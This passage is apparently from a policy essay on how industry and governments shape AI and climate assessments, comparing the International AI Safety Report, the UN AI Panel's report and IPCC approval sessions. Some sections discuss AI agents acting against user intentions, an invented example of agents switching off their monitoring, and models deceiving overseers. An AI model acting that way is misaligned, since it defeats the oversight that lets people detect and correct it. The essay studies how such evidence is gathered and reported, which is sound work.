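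Evaluators may also soften a report to preserve their access. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own information. Each could also leave partway through without METR telling anyone, so readers could not know whether another company had dropped out. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had influenced which redactions it contested. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

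Leaving out a claim that isn't solidly defensible can be good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would have wanted the omitted comparisons. An international panel that relies on such reports inherits these omissions, even if none of its members has ever worked for a developer.

### How often do agents misbehave inside companies?

To report how often AI agents knowingly act against their instructions in internal use, assessors need the number of incidents, the number of tasks, and an estimate of how many incidents went unnoticed.

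Public documents contain only part of the evidence that developers hold. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, companies shared two anonymously, and 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more than OpenAI, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave more often. A panel that ranked companies by them would penalize companies for disclosing incidents. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or never reported.

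An invented example shows why the undetected incidents matter. A developer's agents carry out 2 million tasks in three months, and its staff, counting honestly, confirm 120 incidents, or 6 in every 100,000 tasks. Evaluators inside the company then read a random sample of 5,000 tasks and find four incidents, or 80 in every 100,000. At that rate there would have been about 1,600 incidents, and the company would have caught fewer than one in ten. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 200 in every 100,000. Even the low end is more than three times the company's figure.

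The table shows what a report could print about this developer, depending on how the panel got its evidence.

| Route | What the report could say |
|---|---|
| Published documentation | "The developer has described nine incidents. It has not published the number of tasks, so the rate is unknown." |
| Written submission | "The developer told the panel that it confirmed 120 incidents in 2 million tasks. The panel could not check either number." |
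| Hearing | "An executive testified that staff confirmed 120 incidents in 2 million tasks, and that they review only tasks flagged by monitoring software." |
| Confidential access | "Two panel members read the incident log and counted 120 confirmed incidents. They did not see tasks that raised no alarm." |
| Government testing | "In an agency's tests of the same model, agents misbehaved in 3 of 1,000 tasks. The rate in internal use may differ." |
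| Legal powers | "Records obtained by a regulator show 120 confirmed incidents in 2 million tasks, and 300 alerts that nobody investigated." |
| Evaluators inside the company | "Evaluators found four incidents in a random sample of 5,000 tasks. The developer removed the descriptions of the incidents before publication." |

If the developer's terms resembled Transluce's and the model was internal-only, the evaluators could not publish the figure in the last row. The panel should then say that the evaluators studied the question and that the developer's terms kept the result private. If it wrote only that "evidence on internal misbehavior remains limited", readers would assume that nobody had looked.

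METR already labels its model assessments "Partnership" or "No company involvement". An international panel could label each main finding in slightly more detail, stating who produced the evidence, who outside the company checked it, and whether the company removed anything important. These labels would take a line or two and would have distinguished the doubling time from the code figure in the UN AI Panel's report.

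The panel should not automatically have less confidence in a finding because it is labelled as coming from a company. A developer has little reason to invent incidents, so its statement that it confirmed 120 is good evidence that at least 120 occurred, but poor evidence that there were no others. The panel could reasonably report "at least 120" based on the company's statement alone, but it should not report a rate of 6 in every 100,000 unless someone independent has also checked the tasks that raised no alarm.

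## Reviewing drafts and recording disagreement: two AI reports of 2026

After an assessment team has gathered its evidence, developers can still influence the wording by commenting on drafts or helping to write them. Companies reviewed a draft of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, while company employees helped write the UN AI Panel's 2026 preliminary report.

### Eighteen companies as reviewers

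Outside specialists read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues then sent a combined draft to experts nominated by governments and international organizations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society.

The industry reviewers came from Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Domyn, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, HumAIn, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Qhala. Some of these companies' interests conflict with each other. OpenAI, for example, keeps its leading models closed, while Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download. None of the companies is a leading Chinese developer, although China nominated one of the government experts. About 30 civil society organizations also reviewed the draft, but one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's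 technology industry.

No listed writer gives an AI developer as an affiliation. Most work at universities, research institutes or nonprofits. One works at Apollo Research, which later began evaluating OpenAI's models from inside the company. The acknowledgments thank about 70 informal reviewers by name only, so readers have to look up who employs them.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the written procedures, which give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The government-nominated experts must meet at least twice, and the Chair tries to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides, and any expert who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

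The UK government wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before later reports. The summary on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, last updated in July 2025, still says that the report can note dissenting views. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 arrangement slightly differently. The Chair has "ultimate responsibility", but the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

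Under either description, a developer that disliked a finding could send the writers contrary test results. If the writers were unconvinced, the developer could do little except appeal to Bengio.

That protects candor, but it relies heavily on one person's judgment. Bengio often warns in public about catastrophic harm from AI, so a company whose view on loss of control was rejected could blame the Chair's bias. Such a complaint would be hard to answer, because the procedures don't require anyone to publish the reviewers' comments or explain how the writers handled them. The procedures call for openness about contributors' interests, but the list of contributors gives only affiliations, not shares or research funding.

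### Company employees among 40 authors

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows which four people Oweke counted as employees of large US technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

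Their jobs create different conflicts of interest. Nickel leads research on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, which is closely related to the subject of the Panel's findings on loss of control. Tadesse's lab develops applications with governments and nonprofits, so a finding about loss of control would affect Microsoft more than the lab.

Two other members have senior roles at companies with an interest in AI. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Counting them, six of the 40 members (15%) have such roles. Several academics on the Panel have also founded smaller firms.

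The UN General Assembly's (2025) resolution allows no more than two Panel members with the same nationality or affiliation. This prevents one company from dominating the Panel, but it doesn't limit the total number of members from companies. Five developers could each have two employees on the Panel, together making up a quarter of its members.

Governments changed the wording on conflicts of interest while they negotiated the resolution. The UN General Assembly's (2025) June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". Its July draft required disclosure, both at nomination and throughout a member's term, but removed the words "actual, potential and perceived", which may have narrowed the duty. The July draft also didn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

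Members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. As with the ozone committees' travel costs, the lack of pay favors people whose employers have a reason to give them time for the work.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says each member promises not to take instructions from any government or other source. The United Nations (2026) went further in its press release for the report, calling members "independent of any government, company or institution". Meta may not tell Nickel what to write, but Nickel is still an employee who depends on the company for a salary, so "free from instructions" would have been more accurate.

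Governments were concerned about other interests too. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The Panel first met in March 2026, then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch on July 1 that members had written the report in about a month and a half. In its account of the process, the Panel mentions no outside review of the draft and describes wider consultation with experts as a later step. The companies that reviewed the International AI Safety Report therefore seem to have had no formal chance to comment on this one, except through any employees who were on the Panel.

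### Four findings side by side

If including company staff as authors had weakened the UN report, its findings on subjects unwelcome to the companies might be milder than those in the International AI Safety Report. The table compares short passages from both reports on four such subjects.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of safety tests | "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment" | "Safety evaluation methodologies are currently designed largely by the companies being evaluated" | UN, narrowly |
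| Loss of control | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | "Current oversight mechanisms are unable to adequately manage this" | UN |
| Commercial incentives against disclosure | "developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary" | "Frontier AI developers retain proprietary visibility of the systems they have built" | International AI Safety Report |
| Concentration of power | "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure" | "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability" | UN, clearly |

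The Panel is blunter about who designs safety tests, but Bengio and colleagues explain better how the tests fail. They describe a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories. They still scored about as well on benchmarks (standardized tests) as more reliable versions, so a company could test such a model honestly and miss the problem.

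The Panel also makes a stronger claim about deception than Bengio and colleagues do, with weaker support. It writes that deception is "increasingly observed in practice", but the only source cited in that passage is a survey from 2024, which can't show an increase since then. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had shown rudimentary forms of such behavior in laboratory experiments, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

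The two reports differ more on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues explain that some experts think AI could cause human extinction and others find this implausible. They say a disaster would require an AI system to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and access to places where it could do damage. The Panel's main passage on the subject says that the risk grows as systems act more independently, and lists ways a model might deceive its overseers. It doesn't mention that experts disagree. A minister would probably find the Panel's version more alarming but would learn more from Bengio and colleagues.

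Bengio and colleagues explain why companies keep information to themselves. They accept that secrecy about training data can protect intellectual property and security, but add that it can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. They also warn that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. These points stayed in after five leading US developers reviewed the draft. The Panel describes what outsiders can't see but says less about the companies' motives.

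The International AI Safety Report uses gentler wording in one sentence, which says that commercial considerations often make it "difficult" for companies to share information about their development processes and risk assessments. A company that could share its risk assessment but would lose an advantage by doing so is unwilling to share it. The executive summary is more exact when it says that developers have "incentives" to keep information private.

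The Panel is much stronger on concentrated power than Bengio and colleagues. It reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. It warns that high market concentration can let firms overcharge, and raises the possibility of regulatory capture. Bengio and colleagues mainly discuss concentration as a technical weakness, because a fault in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. Microsoft, Google and Meta would have good reason to dislike the Panel's account, yet people from all three were among its authors.

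### Why the comparison proves little

The stronger wording in the UN report is some evidence that a few company authors don't inevitably weaken a text, but it is not good evidence that they had no effect, because nobody knows what the other 36 members would have written without them. Nickel or Barral might have argued for a milder sentence and lost, or might have supported the blunt one.

The two reports also shared some contributors. Bengio led or co-led both, and Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The Panel cites that report for its bluntest remark about safety tests, the warning that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. The remark is therefore partly a summary of a report that the same companies had reviewed.

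Bengio and colleagues also used older evidence, published before December 2025, while some of the Panel's figures run to May 2026. AI agents improved quickly in those five months, so the earlier statement that systems could not yet escape control may have become outdated rather than been diluted.

The reports also differ in scope and length. The International AI Safety Report spends about 150 pages on emerging risks, while the Panel covers those risks along with farming, education, children's rights and much else in fewer than 50. A short report has less room for qualifications and so tends to sound more forceful. The Panel's broader remit also gave it more reason to discuss political power, which the International AI Safety Report had largely excluded by narrowing its scope.

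Companies were involved in both reports in some way, so neither shows what a team without them would have written. The two-team trial suggested earlier would be more informative than any comparison of these reports.

### What "broad consensus" means

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that its report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom "is expected to endorse every single point". It also says that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

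Ressa described the agreement differently at the launch. According to the United Nations' automatically generated transcript, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Ressa said that the members had built "toward the center" and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation.

The difference affects how much power the company employees had, because a single employee could have held out for weaker wording only if all 40 members had to agree. Ressa may have been speaking loosely, but readers can't tell which rule the Panel used.

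Tucker and colleagues criticized this lack of clarity a week after the launch. They pointed out that the Panel has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and argued that the report had smoothed over the disagreement. They wrote that disagreement "is to be expected" among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions.

Their criticism is right about loss of control, where the Panel's main passage leaves out a well-known dispute. It applies less to the economic effects of AI, where the Panel describes disagreement among economists in detail. The Panel reports one estimate that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital) over ten years. Other estimates put the gain in economic output at 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The Panel also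 contrasts a fall in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect.

Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel for three changes:

- A published method that says how members weigh evidence, choose priorities, treat minority views and decide what counts as consensus.
- A record of how the report came about, including meeting summaries, submitted evidence and responses to experts' comments.
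- Competing views in the text wherever members disagree, with standard terms for how certain each finding is.

They made two further proposals to governments and the UN Secretariat. One is a permanent conflict-of-interest committee, with rules on recusal and published declarations from every member. The other is to pool donations and separate the scientists from their secretariat. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry. The Panel's report lists them but gives no amounts or conditions.

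The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Bengio had already responded to one of these concerns at the launch, when asked why the Panel made no recommendations. He said that "the truth gets distorted" when facts mix with preferences, citing the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the Panel to keep science and policy separate. This explains why governments did not negotiate the text, but not how the members settled their own disagreements.

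The report also answers part of the complaint about the secretariat. Three editors from the United Nations University helped draft it. They report to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. But the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat as a whole. Oweke wrote that governments had not wanted that office in the role and had preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN.

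### Five ways to record disagreement

A panel can deal with disagreement in several ways besides declaring a broad consensus. Suppose a 40-member panel is writing up the invented finding about AI agents that switch off their monitoring, and four members think some safeguards are reliable. The table shows what the panel could print.

| Method | What the report could print | What readers still could not tell |
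|---|---|---|
| Broad consensus | "No current safeguard reliably prevents this." A note at the front says that members need not endorse every point. | Whether anyone objected to this finding |
| Published range | "Members estimated that the best safeguard stops 50% to 95% of attempts, with a median of 65%." | Who gave which estimate, and why |
| Confidence term | "No current safeguard reliably prevents this (medium confidence)." | Whether the evidence is thin or members read it differently |
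| Signed dissent | The finding, with a footnote in which two members give their names, employers and reasons for thinking that monitoring works on short tasks | How many others had doubts but did not sign |
| Comments with replies | The finding, and in an annex: "A developer asked us to delete this. It sent no test results, so we kept it." | What people said in private |

Broad consensus is quick and stops one member from blocking a finding. It also partly protects company employees who support a conclusion their employer dislikes, because a manager can't be sure who endorsed it. But it gives the same protection to employees who fought to weaken the text.

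A range works only for questions with a numerical answer. In the earlier example of ten authors, the report would give "1% to 20%, with a median of 9.5%". Only the developer's employee estimated 1%, but the company could quote that figure as though it were as well supported as the median. Leaving out the highest and lowest estimates would give a range of 5% to 18%. Publishing every estimate, with each author's reasons, would be better still.

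Ranges can also show why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues included four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, from stagnation to faster progress. In a large survey of economists and other forecasters cited by the Panel, most of the disagreement was about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI progress, rather than how fast AI would advance. Governments can learn from this that better forecasts of AI capabilities would settle only part of the disagreement.

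Standard confidence terms would make some of the Panel's language more useful. The Panel wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and one reader could take "may" to mean a 1% chance while another takes it to mean 40%. But the terms would also allow dilution, because a company employee who can't get a finding removed might still persuade colleagues to lower its confidence rating from high to medium. The Panel should therefore record separately how good the evidence is and how far the authors agree about it.

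A signed dissent in a footnote keeps the main finding intact. The dissenters have to explain themselves, and readers can see whether they share an employer or an interest. But a company could quote the footnote as proof that "scientists disagree", as tobacco companies did with the research they paid for. It would help to limit each dissent to a short statement with evidence and to print how many members supported the main text, since "36 of 40 members" is harder to misrepresent than a footnote alone.

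Dissents protect a report less if someone can still refuse to approve it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a council of governments approve the finished report, if necessary by a two-thirds vote. On a 40-country council like the one Morse and colleagues proposed, 27 countries would have to agree to change a sentence, but 14 could block approval of the whole report. They could threaten to do so to bargain over a sentence they didn't have the votes to change.

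Outside reviewers have no vote to explain, so the best way to record their disagreement is to publish their comments and the writers' replies, as the IPCC already does. The International AI Safety Report could publish the comments from its 18 companies alongside the final text. Readers could then see whether a developer had corrected an error or asked for softer wording. Companies might be less frank if they knew their comments would be published. They could ask the writers to black out confidential details, as evaluators inside companies already have to do, and the writers could note that details had been removed.

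An AI assessment could combine these methods without much delay by having authors sign their dissents, publishing reviewers' comments with replies, and giving a range for numerical questions. Signed dissents are more important for the UN AI Panel, because some of its authors work for developers, while published comments are more important for the International AI Safety Report, where companies act only as reviewers.

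### Successive drafts of an EU rulebook

Readers can follow changes more closely when the drafters publish each version. The European Union did this for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, including Bengio as chair of one working group, and nearly 1,000 participants took part. The European Commission published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

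The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, but the March draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

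Google, Meta and technology trade groups had complained during the drafting that the code went beyond the AI Act. They objected particularly to its copyright rules and to compulsory testing by outside evaluators. The final code kept the testing requirement but exempted models similar to one already shown to be safe and companies that could not find qualified evaluators.

The drafts show what changed but not who caused the changes. Developers had an obvious reason to want a shorter list of compulsory risks. There was also a reasonable case for treating discrimination separately, because other parts of the AI Act already regulate the use of AI in hiring and similar decisions. Published comments with replies would have helped readers tell these explanations apart.

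Drafters can soften a rule without diluting it. If a company shows that a 30-day test costs far more than a 20-day test and finds almost nothing extra, they can reasonably choose 20 days, because they are balancing safety against cost and companies can fairly argue about the cost. An assessment that reports how often agents switch off their monitoring involves no such trade-off. If the tests found a rate of 6%, the cost of a remedy doesn't change that figure.

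The EU's drafters also needed companies to sign, because the code is voluntary and would have had little effect without signatories. Some bargaining was therefore hard to avoid. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies don't need to sign a scientific assessment, so its writers could publish successive drafts, as the EU did, and still refuse to bargain over the findings.

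## Approving the summary line by line

Governments must approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers by consensus, one sentence at a time, but they do not negotiate the wording of either AI assessment. Companies have no vote in the IPCC's approval sessions, so those sessions show how much an interested party can change by acting through a government.

### Inside a session

The scientists in charge of each volume choose a drafting team, usually two authors per chapter, to condense more than 1,000 pages into about 30. Governments send written comments, and the team has roughly two weeks to revise the text. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how carefully the organizers time the release of the revised text, often only a day or even an hour before the session. Governments that see it too early can prepare stronger objections, but releasing it too late means the meeting opens with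 complaints.

A session normally lasts about five days. Staff project the text on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. Its authors explain the evidence from the podium. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the chapters support them. According to De Pryck, governments cannot in practice change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did.

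The authors used this power in March 2023, when governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the synthesis report, which combines the main findings of the whole assessment. Germany wanted a sentence about new technology to sound more positive, but the authors refused, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). When Ecuador questioned another sentence's "high confidence" rating, the chair replied that the authors were responsible for such ratings.

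The authors can therefore block a sentence that contradicts the chapters, but they cannot make governments accept a well-supported one. Still, governments don't always get the deletions they ask for. In Interlaken, India wanted to remove a sentence saying that carbon dioxide levels were the highest in at least two million years. Nineteen other governments objected, and the sentence passed unchanged.

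When the plenary can't agree, the chair sends the dispute to a smaller group, either an informal "huddle" in a corridor or a "contact group" led by two delegates. Delegates there question the authors, send photographs of new wording to their capitals and sometimes phone a minister for instructions. Any compromise goes back to the plenary, where governments can still object. The rules allow a footnote recording the disagreement, but delegates dislike seeing their country named in one and often delete the passage instead.

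Few governments can take part fully. Hughes calculates that 104 of the 177 countries that have attended the final session of an assessment cycle sent one delegate on average, and a lone delegate cannot attend contact groups that meet at the same time. In the sessions of 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

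Participation shrinks further on the last night. The Interlaken session ended 49 hours late. By the final day no African delegates remained, and after Brazil's delegate left, there were none from South America either. When China asked why "countries" had become "regions" in one passage, an author said the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and couldn't remember, and they changed it back. The remaining delegates informally agreed to alter the text only when absolutely necessary, out of fairness to those who had left.

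### Why delay works

A delegation can get a sentence removed without winning the argument about it. It can keep objecting, ask for definitions, or reopen passages that the plenary has already approved. It can also skip the huddle where others work out a compromise, then reject the result because it wasn't there. Small delegations often miss these meetings because they have too few people, so the chair can't easily treat absence as a tactic.

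At the end of the second day, delegates are often still discussing the opening paragraphs. Suppose they have ten hours left to approve 20 sentences, and one delegation objects to one of them. After four hours of argument, six hours remain for the other 19. Governments that would have defended the disputed sentence earlier in the week now risk losing the entire summary if they keep defending it. The delegation that would least mind having no summary can hold out longest, and deleting the sentence is the quickest way to finish.

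Chairs can respond by scheduling the hardest passages early. Authors can threaten to resign, as they did in 2014 when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. The delegates reached agreement the next day. Authors probably can't use that threat often. Delegations that obstruct too often also make others less willing to accommodate them.

### Lobbyists in the room

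In 1990 representatives of oil and coal companies, along with environmental groups, attended the meeting that approved the IPCC's first summary on climate science. Observers could take the floor and suggest wording. During the second assessment, a co-chair asked them to leave the floor to governments.

This did not end the lobbying. At the 1995 session in Madrid, Don Pearlman, an industry lobbyist, exchanged notes with the Saudi delegation while it delayed approval with repeated objections. The accounts that Hughes cites do not establish what was in the notes. Saudi Arabia also had its own reasons to protect oil sales, so it might have raised the same objections without them. The episode shows that a lobbyist who could no longer speak could still work with a delegation, but not how much his advice changed.

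The Saudi delegation missed a huddle in Madrid and later objected to the text drafted there. Ben Santer, a lead author, protested. The head of the delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". But no other government supported Saudi Arabia, which withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

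Observers can speak again today, but they still have no say in whether the text passes. In Interlaken, environmental and religious groups commented on sentences and suggested changes, and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries made a closing statement.

### What 886 changes show

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) provides the most detailed measurement of how approval changes a text. It compares eight final summaries, four from the 2007 assessment and four from the one completed in 2014, with the drafts that governments received. All eight were longer than their drafts, by 17% to 53%.

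They also classified every change to one of them, the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change, assigning each change up to two purposes. Of the 886 changes, the summary's authors made 598 before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. Before the session, the most common purposes were making the text clearer and more scientifically rigorous. During the session, the most common were adding policy-relevant material and making lists of examples more complete.

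If governments had mainly been weakening findings, many of the changes would probably have been to emphasis, balance or the degree of qualification. Those three purposes accounted for 23% of the changes in the session. Some of these changes may have strengthened findings or made them more accurate, while changes classified as adding "policy relevance" could also have softened sentences.

Three of the study's four authors had edited the report it examined, and one of them, Christopher Field, had belonged to the IPCC's elected leadership. Katharine Mach, another of the editors, classified the changes, and Patrick Freeman, the only non-editor, checked her classifications. People who have helped run a process may judge it kindly, but they also know better than an outsider why each change was made. The four published the full list of changes, so skeptics can classify them again.

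A bigger limitation is that the researchers picked the summary they knew best, whose approval session was fairly calm. In that summary, governments and authors deleted about 12 words for every 100 they added. The figure was 33 for the 2014 summary on cutting emissions and 47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, both of which had much angrier sessions. The study's detailed results are therefore weak evidence of what governments do when they disagree most.

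The 598 earlier changes also reflected some government influence. De Pryck notes that written comments help authors identify statements a government is likely to reject, which can lead them to censor themselves. Still, comments alone evidently prompted a great deal of useful editing, and governments can send them without having a veto.

### What governments deleted in 2014

The 2014 summary on cutting emissions grew by 27% overall, but its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. It also lost three figures showing emissions for countries grouped by region or income.

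The figures were sensitive because governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The existing climate treaty divided countries into two groups, and the richer group had led on cutting emissions. Many rich countries wanted to use income to reconsider this division, while some developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep it. A contact group met over three days but did not reach agreement, and governments removed the figures and the related text. Countries that opposed the income groups said they worried that negotiators would use the summary in the talks.

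This is one of the clearest cases of dilution in the climate record. Governments with a stake in the subject removed material that the authors had drafted and supported with evidence, and some of them gave a reason unrelated to whether it was true. They had a fair point that choosing how to group countries is partly a political decision. But the summary could have shown the emissions both ways, and readers would have learned more from that than from leaving both out.

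Some authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, and Robert Stavins, who had drafted the section on cooperation, posted the deleted text on a blog. Scholars could therefore see what had been removed, but a minister reading the official summary could not.

Line-by-line approval can lengthen passages on sensitive subjects as well as cut them. In the 2014 summary on climate science, material on the apparent slowdown in warming grew from 54 words to 128. A box about the climate treaty's main goal grew by a third in the summary on impacts, but governments deleted a box on the same subject from the synthesis summary later that year. Mach and colleagues think the way the chairs manage a session helps explain such differences, so whether a finding survives can depend partly on who is running the meeting.

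### Longer and vaguer: 2022 and 2023

The next summary on cutting emissions, which governments approved online in 2022, grew from 31 pages to 53. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted to make it harder to use. Added explanations can also lengthen a text, so we can't infer a motive from the page count alone.

Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, had a clearer purpose when it intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions. "Unabated" fossil fuels are those burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, so a sentence about ending their use leaves room to keep burning oil with carbon capture.

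News coverage of the 2023 session described more extensive damage. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* relayed a finding that Brazil and Argentina had removed references to the environmental harm of eating meat. It also reported that references to "vested interests" had disappeared. Part of the evidence was a comparison between a draft leaked in 2021 and the 2023 summary, but so much editing happened in between that the comparison can't show who made the cuts. Four people who attended the negotiations did confirm many of the findings to another reporter, though anonymously.

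The same article said that a plain sentence about cheap solar and wind power had become confusing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters were in the room, gives a slightly different account. Late in the session, Denmark, Norway and Germany asked to add that solar and wind electricity was "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors offered a substitute saying that keeping high-emission systems could cost more than switching to cleaner ones "in some regions and sectors", and governments approved it.

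Saudi Arabia therefore seems to have blocked an addition rather than removed a sentence from the draft, but the effect on readers was similar. If the chapters supported the plainer sentence, readers of the summary got a vaguer one because one government objected.

Another change is harder to judge. The draft said that average annual emissions were higher in 2010–2019 than in any earlier decade. China asked for a mention of the changing growth rate, and the authors added that growth had slowed from 2.1% a year to 1.3%. The addition was accurate and useful, but it also made the sentence less alarming, which may have been why China, a large emitter, wanted it.

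### Does approval give governments ownership?

Defenders of line-by-line approval say it gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. Negotiators should find it awkward to dispute a sentence they accepted at an earlier meeting.

Governments treat the summary as important enough to argue about all night. Campaign groups have also used approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy. A court may give more weight to a statement that a government accepted than to one that only scientists signed.

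But a government that shares ownership of a summary can still distance itself from the report. In October 2018 the United States approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the report's findings. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia later refused to welcome the report, though all four had been able to shape the summary's wording.

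A second defense, which is mostly true, is that governments negotiate only the summary and leave the chapters alone. The IPCC says that governments accept the chapters as a whole without discussing each line. After that, authors can make only minor corrections and changes needed for consistency with the approved summary, and they must list the consistency changes in writing. Negotiating the summary can therefore change the chapters, but only in a limited way.

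Governments sometimes try to extend line-by-line approval to the longer report. In Interlaken, Saudi Arabia asked the authors to delete a sentence from the synthesis report because it was no longer in the summary. An author replied that they had cut it only to save space. Switzerland pointed out that the summary has to be based on the longer report, not the reverse.

Intact chapters are also of limited help because few people read them. Authors told Hughes that usually only reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter. A researcher or lawyer can look up a finding that appears only in a chapter, but most ministers will never see it.

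### The report with no approved summary

The *Global Environment Outlook* shows what can happen when authors don't give way. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published it since 1997, each edition with a summary that governments negotiated. For the seventh edition, GEO-7, 287 experts from 82 countries wrote the text and more than 800 people reviewed it, according to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*.

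Governments met in Nairobi for five days in October 2025 to approve the summary. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to minutes described in AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025). Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies. A *Guardian* article reposted by Witness Radio lists plastics and eating less meat as further disputed topics, and names Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina among the objectors.

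The scientists refused to change their findings, and about 70 governments could not agree on a text. The full report appeared that December without an approved summary, which had never happened before. Kapital FM's *UN Report ‘Hijacked’ By US, Others On Fossil Fuels* (2025) quotes Robert Watson, one of the report's chairs, who told the BBC that a few countries had "hijacked the process". Watson said the United States had stayed away until the end, then joined remotely to reject most of the report. Small edits would probably not have won over the United States, so the scientists may have had less to gain from compromise than it seems.

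The UK, speaking for 28 countries, told the meeting that "science is not negotiable". That is a good answer to a government that disputes a measurement, but a weaker one when the dispute is over a recommendation. GEO-7 made many recommendations, including a rapid move away from fossil fuels. Scientists can show what burning oil does to the climate, but governments can reasonably disagree about how fast to stop burning it. An AI assessment that makes no recommendations would give governments fewer legitimate grounds to object.

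The lack of a summary had a downside. Henri Rueff, a coordinating lead author, said in an interview with Allheilig, *We need stronger international cooperation, not less*, that findings without government endorsement lose the political legitimacy they need to drive collective action. At the UN Environment Assembly that December, governments could not agree on how to refer to GEO-7 in their decision on the UN Environment Programme's strategy, so they omitted the reference. But they welcomed the launch of GEO-7 in a ministerial declaration, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records. An approved summary might not have helped with the strategy, since the governments that blocked the summary could still have blocked the reference to GEO-7.

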